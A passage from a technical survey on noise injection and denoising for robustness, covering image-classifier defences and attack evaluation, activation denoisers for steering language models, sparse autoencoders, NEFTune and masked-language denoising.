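| Removing noise | No cleaning | 82.58% | 31.66% | 0.31% | 0.00% |
| Removing noise | $\sigma = 70$ | 78.68% | 53.66% | 34.61% | 23.24% |
| Removing noise | $\sigma = 140$ | 70.69% | 53.12% | 39.82% | 33.70% |

The first two rows compare the pretraining tasks alone. Under PGD, the difference between 0.25% and 0.31% is about 30 images out of 50,000. Under AutoAttack, neither network classified any of the 5,000 test images correctly. You et al. point to the gain of about three percentage points under the one-step attack as a benefit of noise pretraining, but ten steps are enough to remove it. With SimMIM, the other masking method, accuracy under PGD rose from 1.13% to 2.02%, and both networks again scored zero under AutoAttack.

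They also ran adversarial training starting from each encoder. The resulting classifiers scored 34.56% and 34.84% under AutoAttack, compared with 19.50% for a network trained adversarially from scratch. Pretraining clearly helped, but it made almost no difference whether the encoder had learned to fill in masks or remove noise.

This is strong evidence that an encoder pretrained with noise and then fine-tuned in the usual way doesn't resist attacks. It doesn't quite settle whether the pretrained features were ever stable, because fine-tuning changes the encoder and could have undone some of the benefit. To test that, we would have to freeze the encoder and attack a classifier trained on its features.

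### Cleaning the image before classifying it

The last two rows of the table show De³, a defence by You and colleagues that uses the decoder engineers normally discard. De³ adds Gaussian noise to the incoming image, whether or not it contains an attack, then reconstructs the image with the pretrained encoder and decoder, whose weights are frozen. The reconstruction goes to a separate classifier, which You and colleagues initialised from the same pretrained encoder and fine-tuned on images processed in the same way.

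This defence raises accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 33.70%, but lowers accuracy on clean images from 82.58% to 70.69%. The improvement comes from processing the image at test time, which fits the theory of the denoising loss.

Two things change between rows of the table, because only the classifiers in the last two rows were fine-tuned on reconstructed images. However, You and colleagues also varied the test noise on a single trained model. Its accuracy under PGD rose from almost zero to 31.25%, while its clean accuracy fell by about two points to 79.37%. Fine-tuning alone therefore can't explain the gain.

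The defence works only at noise levels the denoiser has learned to handle. Networks pretrained at a single noise level reconstructed images poorly at other levels, and using them at those levels lowered both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, so You and colleagues drew the level at random. They also tried masking patches at test time and filling them in, which gave 44.96% accuracy on clean images and 2.58% under AutoAttack. However, they mention fine-tuning on reconstructed images only for the noise-trained models, so the comparison may be unfair to masking.

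Their explanation for the defence is that the large random noise swamps the small attack, so the denoiser removes both. But the noise doesn't hide the attack, so the denoiser has to remove it. At $\sigma = 70$, the noise in a typical pixel is 17.5 times the attacker's limit, but along the attack's direction the noise is much smaller than the attack. An ordinary 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so an attack that changes every value by the full limit has a length of 6.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.27 in that direction, which makes the attack 22 standard deviations long.

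De³ also does not restore the original image. At $\sigma = 70$, the reported reconstruction quality corresponds to a typical error of about 11 brightness steps per pixel value, while the attack changes each value by at most 4. The cleaned image is therefore usually farther from the original than the attacked image was. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the same effect with diffusion models, which also clean images by adding noise and removing it. In one of their tests on CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original grew from 1.1 to 3.6. So if De³ removes attacks, it must remove the specific patterns that mislead the classifier while introducing larger errors that are mostly harmless.

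### Whether the attacks were strong enough

Alternatively, the random noise may have made the attacks fail without making the classifier much safer. De³ draws new noise each time it processes an image, so a gradient computed with one draw may point in a poor direction for the next. You et al. regard this as part of the defence, since the attacker can't normally know the noise in advance.

The standard remedy is to average the gradient over many draws, as AutoAttack does in the version for randomised defences that You and colleagues used. They describe their PGD attack only as ten steps, without mentioning averaging. At $\sigma = 70$, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 23.24%, while PGD reduced it only to 34.61%, so the PGD figures overstate the protection.

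Ten steps is a weak test even for an attack that doesn't average over noise draws. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) attacked five earlier randomised defences with ordinary gradient attacks that used a single draw per step. The attacks took 200 to 40,000 steps and succeeded at least 96% of the time. Small steps taken with different draws average out much of the noise.

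Gao and colleagues also argue that part of the protection disappears when engineers train the classifier to cope with the defence. In their example, inputs are single numbers from two classes centred on −1 and +1, each with variance 1. If an attacker can shift an input by 0.5, their formulas give the following shares of initially correct answers that stay correct:

| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those that survive the attack |
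|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84% | 82% |
| Random shift added, with mean 1 and variance 1 | 71% | 86% |
| Same, with the classifier adjusted to it | 76% | 84% |
| Same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84% | 82% |

The noise seems to help only because the share leaves out inputs the classifier got wrong before the attack. If we count all inputs, the undefended classifier gets 69% right under attack and the noisy ones get 61% and 64%. The example suggests caution about protection that comes from randomness, especially since You and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on processed images. It doesn't prove that De³ fails, because it has no denoiser.

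Evaluations of diffusion-based cleaning illustrate how much robustness can be overestimated. Liu and Wei recount that one such method was originally reported to reach 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Two later groups used better gradients and got about 46%. When another team let the attacker know the noise draws, accuracy fell to 16.8%. A real attacker wouldn't know these, so 16.8% is too low as a forecast, but it measures how much of the protection remains without the help of randomness.

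You and colleagues' main results include no such test with known noise, so 33.70% is best treated as an upper estimate of De³'s performance. They describe the defence as comparable to adversarial training because the adversarially trained network scored 34.84%. But that network isn't randomised, so its score is less likely to be inflated by a failed attack. They also acknowledge that newer adversarial training methods did considerably better than either.

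Simpler noise defences also work less well against attackers who know about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests defences on images of the kind that AI agents process, including web-shop pages. With a defence that apparently just adds Gaussian noise, accuracy was 39.6% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 12.1% against one who did. The confidence intervals are wide (28–51% and 5–20%) but don't overlap.

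### Gaussian noise with softened labels

Noise can also help a classifier that isn't trained to reconstruct its input. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) combined Gaussian noise in training with label smoothing, which lowers the target for the right class below the usual 100%. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.2, the target is 82% for the right class and 2% for each of the others.

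On MNIST, they tested each method alone and both together. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ran a static attack with PGD and a direct attack that ran 40 steps of PGD on the defended network itself.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Static attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 99.2% | 89.7% | 11.8% |
| Label smoothing, strength 0.2 | 99.4% | 29.3% | 0.0% |
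| Both | 99.2% | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| Adversarial training | 98.8% | 96.8% | 93.2% |

Under the static attack, noise alone looks as good as noise with label smoothing, but under the direct attack it does 65 percentage points worse. Noise alone gives only a small gain, similar to the moderate one that Ford and colleagues found, and label smoothing alone gives none.

To explain the combined effect, Shafahi and colleagues approximate the network as linear near an image. Let $z_y$ be its score for the right class and $z_k$ its score for a rival. Changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction reduces the gap between the scores by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k$. The smallest change that closes the gap is therefore

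$$\varepsilon_L = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k\|_1}.$$

Label smoothing alone shrinks the gradients, but it also shrinks the gap between the scores, so it does not help. With noise added, the gradients shrink much more than the gap does. This is plausibly because the network must give the same modest confidence to many noisy copies of each image, and a steep function would overshoot on some and undershoot on others.

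On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues got their best results under direct attack with logit squeezing, a penalty on large scores that has a similar purpose. Combined with Gaussian noise, it gave 49.7% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD with changes of up to 8/255, compared with 46.9% for an adversarially trained network. Accuracy fell to 42.4% after 100 steps and 40.9% after 1,000, and the team concedes that its network is less robust than the adversarially trained one under these longer attacks.

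Accuracy also depended on the attack's objective. One network trained with noise and strong label smoothing kept 53.9% accuracy when PGD maximised the usual training loss, but 40.7% when PGD targeted the gap between class scores directly. Only the lower figure is informative, because an attacker can choose the more effective objective.

Some of the gain survived these tests. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets at most 13% right after a single gradient step, far below the 40.9% that remained after 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a network with noise and logit squeezing kept 26.0% accuracy after 200 steps, compared with 16.5% for an adversarially trained network. However, the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, because it had apparently trained on attacks of only two steps. Shafahi and colleagues do not report a longer attack on the MNIST networks, so the 76.8%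 is less certain.

### Changing only when the noise is drawn

The timing of the noise can also change the result. In *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise added in two ways. One version drew new noise for every batch, as denoising training does. The other added noise to each image once and reused that noisy image throughout training.

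The error on clean test images can be split into bias, which measures how wrong the average prediction is, and variance, which measures how much the predictions change when the network trains on different data. With fixed noise, both rose steadily as the noise got stronger. With new noise, the bias also rose, but the variance rose and then fell, peaking near the noise level at which the network could no longer fit its training images. Adversarial training produced the same pattern as new noise.

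Because the two versions used the same kind of noise and network, Yu and colleagues can attribute the difference in variance to redrawing the noise. They can't infer that redrawing makes a network harder to attack, since they measured errors on clean images. If researchers add an attack to such an experiment, it may work well on one network and poorly on the other, even with the same data, architecture and attack budget, particularly if only one network is randomised. One network may then score higher because the attack is less effective on it, and controlling the training can't rule that out.

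## Experiments with noise on token representations

Researchers also add noise to the vectors that language models hold for each token. Some of these experiments test robustness by comparing a system's behaviour on clean and noisy vectors. Others test quality by scoring the text or features that a system produces without added noise. Most of the gains so far are in quality.

### From token vectors to a denoiser

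Luo and colleagues, whose training step we followed earlier, give the most complete version of the procedure:

1. Run a large amount of text through a language model and collect each token's vector at one layer. They collected a billion vectors from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. They used layer 7 of a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters and layer 15 of one with 8 billion.
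2. Standardise the vectors.
3. Mix each vector with Gaussian noise at a random level $t$, $x' = (1-t)x + t\varepsilon$, and train a separate network to undo it.
4. Use either the denoiser's output or its internal features. To use the output, standardise a new vector, add noise, remove it with the denoiser, reverse the standardisation, and put the result back into the language model, which continues from that layer. To use the features, run the denoiser once and record the values of its hidden units.

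At two bytes per entry, a billion vectors from the smaller model would take up about 4 terabytes. The training program therefore fills a buffer with vectors, trains on them, and then empties it.

Step 2 is needed because the effect of a given noise level depends on the size of the vectors. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the vectors have 4,096 entries and an average length of 11.6, so a typical entry has a magnitude of about 0.18. Standard Gaussian noise in 4,096 dimensions has a length of about 64, over five times the length of the vector, so adding it to the raw vectors would leave very little of the signal. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the noise would have a length of only 0.06, and the denoiser could do well by copying its input.

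Choosing one $\sigma$ to match the average length doesn't fully solve this, because some entries may vary much more than others. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 2 and another has 0.02. Noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ is a tenth of the first entry's standard deviation but ten times the second's. After standardisation, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the ratio of noise to signal in every entry is $t/(1-t)$, which is 0.11 at $t = 0.1$ and 1 at $t = 0.5$.

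### How well the denoiser works

Luo and colleagues' denoiser is a stack of 3 to 24 feedforward blocks that processes one token's vector at a time. They first tested whether it had learned what natural vectors look like by generating 50,000 vectors from pure noise and comparing them with real ones. They used the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart the means and covariances of two sets are. For the larger Llama model, the distance was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real vectors. They call the generated vectors "near-indistinguishable" from real ones, which slightly overstates the match, since the distance is more than twice what sampling error alone would produce.

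Their next test replaced real vectors with denoised ones inside the language model. They mixed each token's vector with noise at $t = 0.5$, removed the noise in 20 steps, and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting text. They compared the result with that of a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each vector from a few active features.

| Replacement for the real vectors | Rise in loss, base model | Rise in loss, instruction-tuned model |
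|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder's reconstruction | 0.1976 | 0.2224 |
| Denoiser's output | 0.0513 | 0.0860 |

If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a rise of 0.0513 increases the model's perplexity by about 5%, and a rise of 0.1976 increases it by about 22%. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. Although both replacement networks were trained only on vectors from the base model, they also worked fairly well with a related model.

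This is the closest that Luo and colleagues come to measuring robustness. At $t = 0.5$, the noise is as strong as the signal, and the language model works almost as well on the denoised vectors as on the originals. However, they don't compare this with the model's performance on the noisy vectors, so we can't tell how much damage the denoiser repaired.

The comparison with the sparse autoencoder is also hard to interpret. The denoiser's result depends on $t$, and at $t = 0$ it would reproduce the vector perfectly. The denoiser has 3.4 billion parameters, compared with 1 billion for the sparse autoencoder. Its ability to restore the vector is less surprising than Luo and colleagues find it. They didn't train the network for reconstruction, but predicting their target amounts to predicting the clean vector, as explained earlier.

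Their explanation is that the denoiser's output is slightly altered but still looks like a natural vector, while the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction does not. The 20 steps may help. A one-step denoiser outputs the average of all the plausible clean vectors, which may be unlike any of them, but removing the noise gradually leads to a single plausible vector.

### What more compute buys

For the smaller Llama model, Luo and colleagues trained denoisers with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters and fitted a curve to the training loss:

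$$L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1\, C^{-0.169},$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each 60-fold increase in compute halves the gap between the loss and its estimated floor of 0.52.

For comparison, the best denoiser that only rescales $x'$, without using any dependence between the entries, has a loss of $1/(1 - 2t + 2t^2)$ per entry. Averaged over $t$ from 0 to 1, this is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57. The largest denoiser used about $2 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and the curve gives a loss of about 0.76 at that point. So regularities in the vectors let it remove roughly half of the error that rescaling leaves.

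Scores on the steering and probing tasks in the next part also rose with compute, closely tracking the fall in loss. A lower loss means the model removes random noise better, but it doesn't necessarily resist deliberately chosen perturbations better, as the image experiments showed.

### Correcting deliberate edits

Luo and colleagues built the denoiser mainly for steering, which changes a language model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its token representations while it runs. For example, researchers can average the vectors for positive texts, subtract the average for negative ones, and add the difference to make the output more cheerful. If they add too much, the representations no longer resemble any the model normally computes, and its output becomes incoherent. In one example, a model steered towards positive sentiment continued a sentence about new government plans by writing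 that the government would build "a new 1,000,000,000,000" and kept adding zeros.

Luo and colleagues therefore run the steered vector through the denoiser, again with $t = 0.5$ and 20 steps, before the language model continues. With this correction and steering a third stronger, the model wrote about a railway line 1,000 kilometres long. They also tried the method on sentiment, on 500 features from a sparse autoencoder, and on three personas (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating). In all three settings, the model expressed the intended concept more strongly at a given level of fluency when the correction was applied. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was at least as long as the average token vector.

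These tests involve large, deliberate changes, but nobody searched for a change that would make the denoiser fail, and Luo and colleagues wanted the edit's main effect to survive. The results for the evil persona are a warning against relying on such a denoiser as a defence. The denoiser restored some of the model's fluency but left the malice in place, so at matched fluency the model came across as more evil with the correction than without it.

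We would expect this from the theory, since a denoiser keeps most changes that resemble natural variation. Language models compute vectors for malicious text too, so a vector shifted towards those can look natural. This denoiser also processes each token separately, so it can't detect when a vector that would be normal in another sentence is out of place in this one.

The noise is also too small to hide the edit. If the entries vary about equally, noise at $t = 0.5$ has a standard deviation of at most about 0.18 along the steering direction, in the units of the original vectors. A steering vector of length 11.6 is then more than 60 standard deviations long. If any of the edit disappears, it is because the denoiser removes it, as in the image defence De³.

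Luo and colleagues suggest that a high denoising loss might flag unusual vectors, which could be useful for monitoring. However, the corrected evil persona shows that a vector can be undesirable without being unusual. *UniSteer* (2026) also trains a model of this type on activations, again for steering, here guided by text.

### The denoiser's internal features

The denoiser's hidden units can also serve as features. Luo and colleagues took 113 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a name belongs to a baseball player, and looked for the single number that best predicted each answer. They scored the predictions by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

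| Source of features (larger Llama model) | Best single feature | All features together |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Token vector itself | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Language model's own hidden units | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Denoiser's hidden units | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The denoiser is clearly better when we can use only one feature, but has no advantage when we can use them all. It makes the information easier to find without adding to it, which is valuable for interpreting a model.

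These scores provide little evidence about stability. Luo and colleagues added a little noise to each vector before computing the features, usually at $t = 0.1$, because the denoiser had been trained on noisy inputs. A test of stability would fit a predictor on one version of the vectors and compare its predictions on clean and disturbed copies, ideally with disturbances of several sizes and directions.

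### Noise on a compressed code

*Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* uses an autoencoder to compress four tokens into one vector, so a language model can write four tokens at a time by predicting the next vector. The prediction is never exact, so the decoder has to be robust enough to recover the right tokens from a slightly wrong vector.

An autoencoder trained only for reconstruction could store four tokens in a vector of just 10 numbers and recover over 99.9% of them. But its training did not reward leaving any space around each vector, so a minor change to one could produce unrelated text. The researchers write that it was "practically impossible" to train a good language model on these vectors.

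Three changes add noise to the training. The encoder now outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of the code's 128 entries, and the training program samples the code from the resulting distribution. The program also sets 15% of the code's entries to zero. Finally, it masks 15% of the input tokens and trains the model to reconstruct the complete text, which is denoising in the strict sense.

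As with other noise on a code, the encoder could escape the random draw by making the code very large, and here it could also shrink the noise to nothing. The loss therefore includes a penalty for each entry, with a small weight:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \log \sigma^2 - 1\right).$$

The term $\mu^2$ penalises large codes, and $-\log\sigma^2$ grows without limit as the noise shrinks. Together they set the scale of the noise relative to the code, as standardisation does in Luo and colleagues' procedure.

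The penalty is lowest at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, where an entry is pure noise and contains no information. In one run, 71 of the 128 entries ended up in this state. Removing the reward for pushing an entry's penalty below 0.5 solved the problem.

After training, the noise settled at about $\sigma = 0.3$, and the decoder still recovered more than 99.9% of tokens. This result measures how robust the decoder is to random noise on the code. It doesn't show that the autoencoder can restore 99.9% of missing words, because tokens are masked only during training.

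Even when random noise rarely causes errors, a much smaller aimed change can still cause one. In 128 dimensions, noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ has a typical length of about 3.4. Suppose the decoder gets a token wrong in 0.1% of random draws. If the boundary between right and wrong codes is flat, the nearest error is $3.1\sigma$, or about 0.93, from the code's centre. An aimed change a little over a quarter as long as the typical noise could then change the token.

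To measure quality, the team trained small language models on codes from different autoencoders and scored them with BrierLM, which measures how well a model predicts text (higher is better).

| Autoencoder training | BrierLM |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 3.99 |
| With random codes and the plain penalty | 3.48 |
| With random codes and the corrected penalty | 4.13 |
| With the corrected penalty, code dropout and masked tokens | 4.70 |

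The first row doesn't fit well with the claim that codes trained only for reconstruction are unusable, since the language model reached 85% of the best score. The size of the code may explain the difference. The claim follows a description of a code with 10 numbers, while the autoencoders in this table apparently used 128, which leaves more space between the codes for different texts. So a small code may need noise in training to be usable at all, while a larger one is usable without it but still benefits from it.

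Reconstruction accuracy stayed high for codes of 32, 64, 128 and 256 numbers, while the language model's score varied and was best at 128. These differences could not have been found by measuring reconstruction accuracy alone.

### Denoising sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a language model's vectors down into features that people can interpret, such as "measurements in metres". The autoencoder turns each vector into a code with many more entries, only a few of which are active at once. Pan, Wang and Lei, in *Beyond Sparsity*, found that many of these features duplicate each other. In a standard sparse autoencoder, only about 85% were unique. For example, two features might stand for almost exactly the same thing, such as words ending in "ing".

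Pan and colleagues applied denoising by randomly dropping parts of the input vector and training a sparse autoencoder to rebuild the original. They tested this on two small Pythia language models, with 70 and 160 million parameters. With denoising, the features pointed in more varied directions and covered a wider range of meanings, and they were no harder to interpret. They also report better reconstruction.

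This seems to conflict with the compressed code for text, where the researchers dropped entries specifically to make the code more redundant. The difference is probably due to where the damage occurs. When training randomly deletes entries of the code, a second copy of a feature is a useful backup. When the input is damaged, both copies read the same damaged vector and tend to go wrong together. The second copy also takes up one of the few active places, which a different feature could use to help fill in what is missing.

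Pan and colleagues measure two aspects of feature quality: how varied the features are and how easy they are to interpret. Variety doesn't imply stability, because two very different features can each be sensitive to small changes in the input. These measures also don't show how the features respond to an attack on the sparse autoencoder.

A related method adds noise to the text instead of the vector. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replace 30% of the tokens with "..." before the language model reads them, then train a sparse autoencoder on the resulting vectors. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the vectors from the masked text, not those from the original text, so the method adds noise without training the autoencoder to remove it.

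They mainly target feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. For instance, a feature for words that start with S may stop responding to short words. Masking breaks up the word combinations that encourage this. At the strictest sparsity setting, with 20 active features, the absorption score (higher is better) rose from 86.1 to 88.5 for a Pythia model and from 90.8 to 94.6 for a Gemma model.

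The improvements that Narayanaswamy and colleagues describe as consistent are more mixed in their tables. Across five measures and four sparsity levels, masking gave the better score in 14 of 20 comparisons for Pythia and 10 of 20 for Gemma. We would expect the Gemma result if masking made no difference overall, although some of the individual gains are large.

They also tested robustness to natural change by training simple classifiers on the features and testing them on eight datasets that differed from the training data. Masking improved the average score by about 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma. Classifiers that used the language model's own vectors still did better than those that used the sparse features.

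*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) measures stability more directly, in language models that write by gradually filling in masked text, so the amount of masking varies in normal operation. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on vectors from all masking levels, and the strength of the resulting features varied by less than 15% between levels. This is good evidence of stability under one kind of random damage, but it alone doesn't show whether the varied training data caused the stability.

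### Fine-tuning with noisy embeddings

Adding noise to a language model's embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each token before the first layer, can also help it learn to follow instructions. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds random noise to the embeddings of each training example and otherwise trains the model as usual. The model is trained to predict the right response without having to restore the original embeddings, so this too is noise injection without denoising.

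For a text of $L$ tokens whose embeddings have $d$ entries each, they draw every noise value uniformly between

$$-\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{Ld}}.$$

The noise for the whole text then has a norm of about $\alpha/\sqrt{3}$, regardless of the number of tokens. With $\alpha = 5$, $d = 4{,}096$ and 100 tokens, the limit for each entry is 0.0078. With 400 tokens the limit is half that, so each token in a longer text gets less noise.

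Descriptions of noise strength can therefore be hard to compare. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) uses uniform noise "with magnitude 0.1" to train a model that finds names and amounts in financial text. This noise is 13 times stronger than in the 100-token example if 0.1 is the limit for each entry, but 50 times weaker if 0.1 is the value of $\alpha$.

This method's best-known result is on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Adding noise during fine-tuning raised the win rate of a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters from 29.8% to 64.7%. With other training data, the gain was 8 to 9 percentage points. *SymNoise* (2023), which uses symmetric, opposing noise, raised the 64.7% result to 69.0%.

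The model trained with noise also wrote answers almost three times as long, and judges tend to prefer long answers. To test whether length explained the gain, Jain and colleagues used an older LLaMA model, which won 32% of comparisons when trained without noise and 62% when trained with it. Asking the model trained without noise for long and comprehensive answers raised its win rate to 48%. Forcing it to write at least 250 tokens made its answers as long as the noise-trained model's, but raised its win rate only to 39%. So length alone probably doesn't explain the gain, although the model asked for long answers still wrote much less than the noise-trained one.

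Jain and colleagues suggest that noise stops the model from memorising the exact wording of a small training set. As evidence, they report that the noise-trained model had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on another dataset. Its scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. They concede that they don't fully understand why the method works and didn't rigorously test safety or reliability, including whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

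*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) tests whether noisy embeddings also make models robust to damaged text, using models fine-tuned with only 200 examples. On questions about Wikipedia passages, noisy embeddings raised accuracy by 0.8 points on clean text, 0.3 points with swapped words, and 0.8 points with words replaced by others that sound the same. On questions about tweets, the score rose by 3.6 points with deleted characters but fell by 1.8 points with deleted words. These changes are uneven and much smaller than the gain on AlpacaEval.

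The size of the noise may be part of the reason. Jain and colleagues added noise to the embeddings of 5,200 training examples and checked which token each noisy embedding was closest to. At every noise strength they used for training, it was always the original token. Replacing a word in the text, by contrast, moves the embedding all the way to a different token's embedding.

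## Experiments with noisy words and characters

Gaussian noise can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't be applied directly to text, because the smallest possible edit to text adds, removes or replaces a whole character. Researchers can add Gaussian noise to the embeddings instead, but the result doesn't correspond to anything a person could type. To corrupt the text itself, they mask, drop, replace or misspell words. They can reduce the number of edits, but no edit can be smaller than one character, and a single edit can reverse the meaning of a sentence, for example by removing "not".

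### Masked language modelling as denoising

Squared error doesn't suit words, since the average of "tea" and "coffee" isn't a word. A text denoiser instead outputs a probability $q_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary at each damaged position, and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the original token. If $p_v$ is the true probability of $v$ given the damaged text, the expected loss is

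$$-\sum_v p_v \log q_v,$$

which is smallest when $q = p$. Suppose the text is "She drank a cup of", followed by a gap, and the missing word is "tea" 60% of the time and "coffee" 40% of the time. Answering 60% and 40% gives an expected loss of 0.67, while a more confident 90% and 10% gives 0.98.

This is the earlier solution, $\mathbb{E}[x \mid x']$, in another form. If we write each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, the average of the possible tokens is the list of probabilities $p$. But there is no score, because we can't differentiate with respect to a word.

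Masked language modelling, the task on which Google trained BERT, is a form of denoising. The training program hides some tokens, and the network must restore them from the rest. Unlike a textbook denoising autoencoder, BERT has no single code for the whole input, and its loss counts only the hidden tokens.

Amador Díaz López (2026), in *BERT Is Already a Denoiser*, measured how well BERT restores masked text without further training. He masked a share of the tokens in 256 passages from WikiText and had BERT fill them in over up to 16 rounds, keeping its most confident guesses each time. BERT restored 61.0% of the hidden tokens when 15% were masked, 37.5% at 45%, 24.4% at 60% and 5.0% at 90%. With everything masked, its output was mostly repetition. Sensible alternatives counted as errors, but the scores may also be inflated because BERT's training data included Wikipedia, the source of the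 passages.

BERT's ability to fill gaps in text didn't make it good at answering multiple-choice science questions. When it had to fill in the answer, it got 11.0% right, and most of its outputs matched none of the options. Fine-tuning on about 100,000 examples raised its accuracy to 28.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

### A denoiser for sentence vectors

BERT is trained to restore missing words, but that doesn't guarantee that its vectors stay the same when words are missing. Heydari and colleagues averaged its token representations to get one vector per sentence, then masked 90% of the content words. The cosine similarity between the vectors of the clean and masked sentences, which is 1 when vectors point in the same direction, fell to about 0.52.

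In 2021, Wang, Reimers and Gurevych introduced TSDAE, a denoising autoencoder that learns sentence vectors without labels by reconstructing corrupted sentences. Heydari and colleagues' later method, the contrastive denoising autoencoder (CDAE), takes less compute because it leaves BERT unchanged and works on the sentence vectors BERT produces. A small encoder $f$ compresses each vector from 768 numbers to 512, then 256, then 128. A decoder $g$ reverses these steps during training, but the 128-number code is the final representation.

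Let $z$ be BERT's vector for a clean sentence and $z'$ its vector for the corrupted version. The reconstruction loss is

$$\frac{1}{768}\Big(\|g(f(z')) - z\|^2 + \|g(f(z)) - z\|^2\Big),$$

so the network has to restore the clean vector from either version. The contrastive loss compares the codes themselves. Scale all codes to length 1, and let $h_i$ and $h'_i$ be the codes of the clean and corrupted versions of sentence $i$ in a batch of 512. The loss for this sentence is

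$$-\log \frac{e^{h_i \cdot h'_i / 0.07}}{\sum_j e^{h_i \cdot h'_j / 0.07}},$$

averaged with the same loss in the other direction, from corrupted to clean. The fraction is the probability of picking the right partner out of 512. If the similarity is 0.8 for the right partner and 0.3 for each of the others, the probability is 71% and the loss is 0.34.

The reconstruction loss trains both the encoder and the decoder, while the contrastive loss trains only the encoder. The contrastive loss acts directly on the code, so the decoder can't lower it by compensating for the encoder, as it can with the reconstruction loss.

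### How well it finds the original sentence

Heydari and colleagues trained CDAE on short sentences from SNLI, a dataset used to study logical relations between sentences. They masked, dropped or replaced 70% of the content words in each training sentence. For testing, they took 3,000 new sentences, corrupted each one at strengths from 10% to 90%, and searched for the clean sentence whose vector was closest to the corrupted one's. Random guessing would succeed once in 3,000 attempts. They compared CDAE with BERT and with two encoders fine-tuned for comparing sentences, Sentence-BERT and SimCSE. SimCSE was the strongest of these three baselines.

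| Corruption of 90% of content words | Original found, CDAE | Original found, SimCSE | Cosine similarity, CDAE | Cosine similarity, SimCSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 66% | 16% | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Dropout | 47% | 13% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Synonyms | 90% | 84% | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The retrieval scores are more informative than the similarities. Under masking, SimCSE finds the right sentence only 16% of the time, even though its similarity of 0.71 is close to CDAE's 0.78, because other sentences are often just as close. Heydari and colleagues also trained CDAE from scratch with six random seeds. Its retrieval scores had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, so luck doesn't explain its advantage.

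But the comparison favours CDAE in other ways. CDAE trained on the same three corruptions used in the test, and its contrastive loss trained it to pick the right partner out of 512, which is nearly the same task as picking it out of 3,000. SimCSE also trained with a contrastive loss, but on pairs of related sentences rather than sentences paired with damaged copies. A fairer test would use a corruption that CDAE had not trained on, such as misspelling.

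CDAE's advantage is largest when 90% of the content words change, but little of the meaning remains at that rate, so it is least clear that stability is desirable. When only 10% change, all the models have similar cosine similarities, and SimCSE does slightly better under masking. Part of CDAE's success at 90% may come from recognising what is left of the sentence. The program drops each content word independently, so a sentence with five content words still has at least one of them in 41% of cases. The function words also remain, and masking preserves the positions of the missing words, which may be why it is easier than dropout.

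We also can't tell how much the denoising contributes, because Heydari and colleagues didn't train a version with only one of the two losses. The contrastive loss might account for most or all of the gain. They list this comparison as future work, along with tests on practical tasks, where too much stability could be harmful. For example, the software that picks out the content words normally labels "not" as an adverb, so unless the program makes an exception, training pulls "The dog is not barking" towards "The dog is barking". Heydari and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who chooses which words to change.

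### Word noise and character noise

According to *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026), Belinkov and Bisk found in 2018 that both natural spelling errors and synthetic ones, such as scrambled letters and simulated keyboard slips, severely damaged machine translation, lowering scores on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by tens of points. In 2019, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton put a word-recognition step in front of the model to defend against deliberate misspellings. Moradi and Samwald extended the tests to BERT-like models in 2021. Commercial systems still usually rely on spelling correction.

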